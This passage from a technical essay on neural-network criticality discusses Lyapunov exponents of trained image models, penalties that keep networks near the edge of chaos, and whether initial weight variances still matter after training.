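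A steady variance doesn't mean the network is critical. The formula for χ1 assumes independent weights, and training makes them dependent. Suppose a 1,000 × 1,000 Gaussian matrix with σ_w² = 1 acquires a learned component that stretches a single direction tenfold. The mean-square weight rises by only 10 per cent, but the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch an input rises from about 2 to about 10. Han's measurements show that training changes the variances, but they don't show which side of the edge the model ends up on.

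Vock and Meisel (2025), in *Critical dynamics governs deep learning*, measured the stretching itself in 80 image-recognition models that others had trained on ImageNet. They took the largest singular value Λ0 of the input-output Jacobian and calculated the Lyapunov exponent

λ0 = (1/L) ln Λ0.

They call a network critical if λ0 is zero and supercritical if it is positive. All 80 models were supercritical, and the more accurate ones were closer to zero. Measures of criticality alone explained 32 to 50 per cent of the variation in accuracy, while measures of model size alone explained 7 to 20 per cent. The pattern also appeared within architectures. When the same models had weights from a newer training recipe, their accuracy was higher by a median of about 2.8 percentage points, and most were closer to criticality.

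These models are not necessarily in the chaotic phase, because λ0 describes the most stretched direction and χ1 describes the average. In a linear network with nine equally wide layers of Gaussian weights and χ1 = 1, the largest singular value is about 5, which gives a λ0 of 0.18. A network can therefore be exactly on the edge of chaos and still count as supercritical. The correlation with accuracy also doesn't show which causes which, since better training could produce both higher accuracy and less extreme stretching.

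Vock and Meisel tested causation by adding to the loss a penalty proportional to the squared distance of λ0 from a target. On MNIST, networks trained with the ordinary loss were supercritical for all four initializations tested. With the penalty and a target of zero, λ0 stayed near zero and test accuracy improved significantly for every initialization. Strong penalties worked less well than moderate ones.

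They also found that training can raise or lower λ0. When a network learned a long sequence of two-class image tasks, λ0 rose and accuracy on new tasks fell. The penalty prevented most of this fall in accuracy. When they repeatedly trained an image generator on its own output, λ0 dropped below zero after about 25 rounds, and the images lost their variety. After 40 rounds, the accuracy of a classifier used to judge the images was at chance level, 10 per cent, without the penalty and 94.7 per cent with it.

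A follow-up weakens the case that criticality itself improves accuracy. Vock and Meisel (2026), in *Adaptive self-organized criticality in deep neural networks*, trained tanh networks with nine hidden layers of 1,000 neurons on MNIST, and plain SGD drove λ0 steadily upwards. They then added a local rule after each SGD step. If a neuron's activation varies too little from image to image, the rule strengthens some of its incoming weights, and if it varies too much, the rule weakens them. Without SGD, this rule brought networks to λ0 ≈ 0 from both sides. Combined with SGD, larger corrections kept the network closer to criticality but made it less accurate, and SGD alone gave the highest accuracy. (The paper gives an initial weight range of ±0.005 for this experiment, which would make χ1 about 0.01 at the start. The range it uses elsewhere, ±0.05, gives about 1.09.)

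The rule uses no information about the task, and its changes to the weights partly opposed those of SGD. The earlier penalty was part of the loss, so gradient descent could search for weights that kept both the penalty and the task error low. Criticality may therefore help when it interferes little with the task, but ordinary training doesn't maintain it. Raghu and colleagues saw a similar drift when a network that started with χ1 = 1 began to stretch curves exponentially during training.

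### Do the initial variances matter after the first steps?

One objection to the theory is that the weights leave their initial distribution as soon as training starts, so calculations about random weights don't describe the trained network. The drift in λ0 supports this objection. So does 2025 work by Kosson and colleagues, which, as summarized by Pot and colleagues, found that maximal-update scaling's assumptions about how updates align with signals hold only briefly in large models trained with Adam. For most of training, weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, keeps updates comparable across widths, and maximal-update scaling acts mainly as a form of learning-rate warmup.

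The objection is not literally true of individual weights. By the estimates above, one step of gradient descent at width 1,000 changes a typical hidden weight by about 0.1 per cent at the neural-tangent end of Yaida's family and about 3 per cent at the maximal-update end. The distribution of the weights hardly changes at first, but training quickly destroys their independence, because the small changes are coordinated and add up across a thousand incoming connections.

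How much the initialization still matters after training therefore depends on s. At the neural-tangent end, the initial kernel determines a very wide network's predictions after training. The chaotic networks of Xiao and colleagues fitted their training images perfectly but did no better than chance on new ones, so training didn't erase the effect of bad initial variances. At the maximal-update end, the hidden signals change substantially, and the objection is stronger.

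Defenders of the principle reply that learning can't start without usable gradients, whatever happens to the weights later. The evidence for this is strong in very deep plain networks. Kaiming He and colleagues found that their 30-layer ReLU network stalled until they corrected the variance of its initial weights, and critical initialization has made plain networks with 10,000 layers trainable.

Shallow networks can learn even when their gradients are far from the critical size. Han trained a ReLU network with three small hidden layers on MNIST, using Adam and 25 initial standard deviations between 0.0001 and 10. Training was stable from about 0.01 to 0.1. For the layers with 64 and 32 inputs, He initialization gives critical values of 0.18 and 0.25, both above this range. At 0.01, the typical signal shrinks by a factor of about 18 to 25 in each layer after the first. Adam can compensate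 for such small gradients, but training failed when the initial standard deviation was below about 0.001.

The reply also explains only how learning starts, not why the initial variances should affect the result. Experiments by Dey and colleagues provide some evidence that they do. Their language models had shortcuts and layer normalization and were trained with AdamW, all of which make training less sensitive to initialization, but the loss after 300 million tokens still depended on the initial standard deviation of the weights. Without the 1/L branch factor, the best standard deviation changed with depth.
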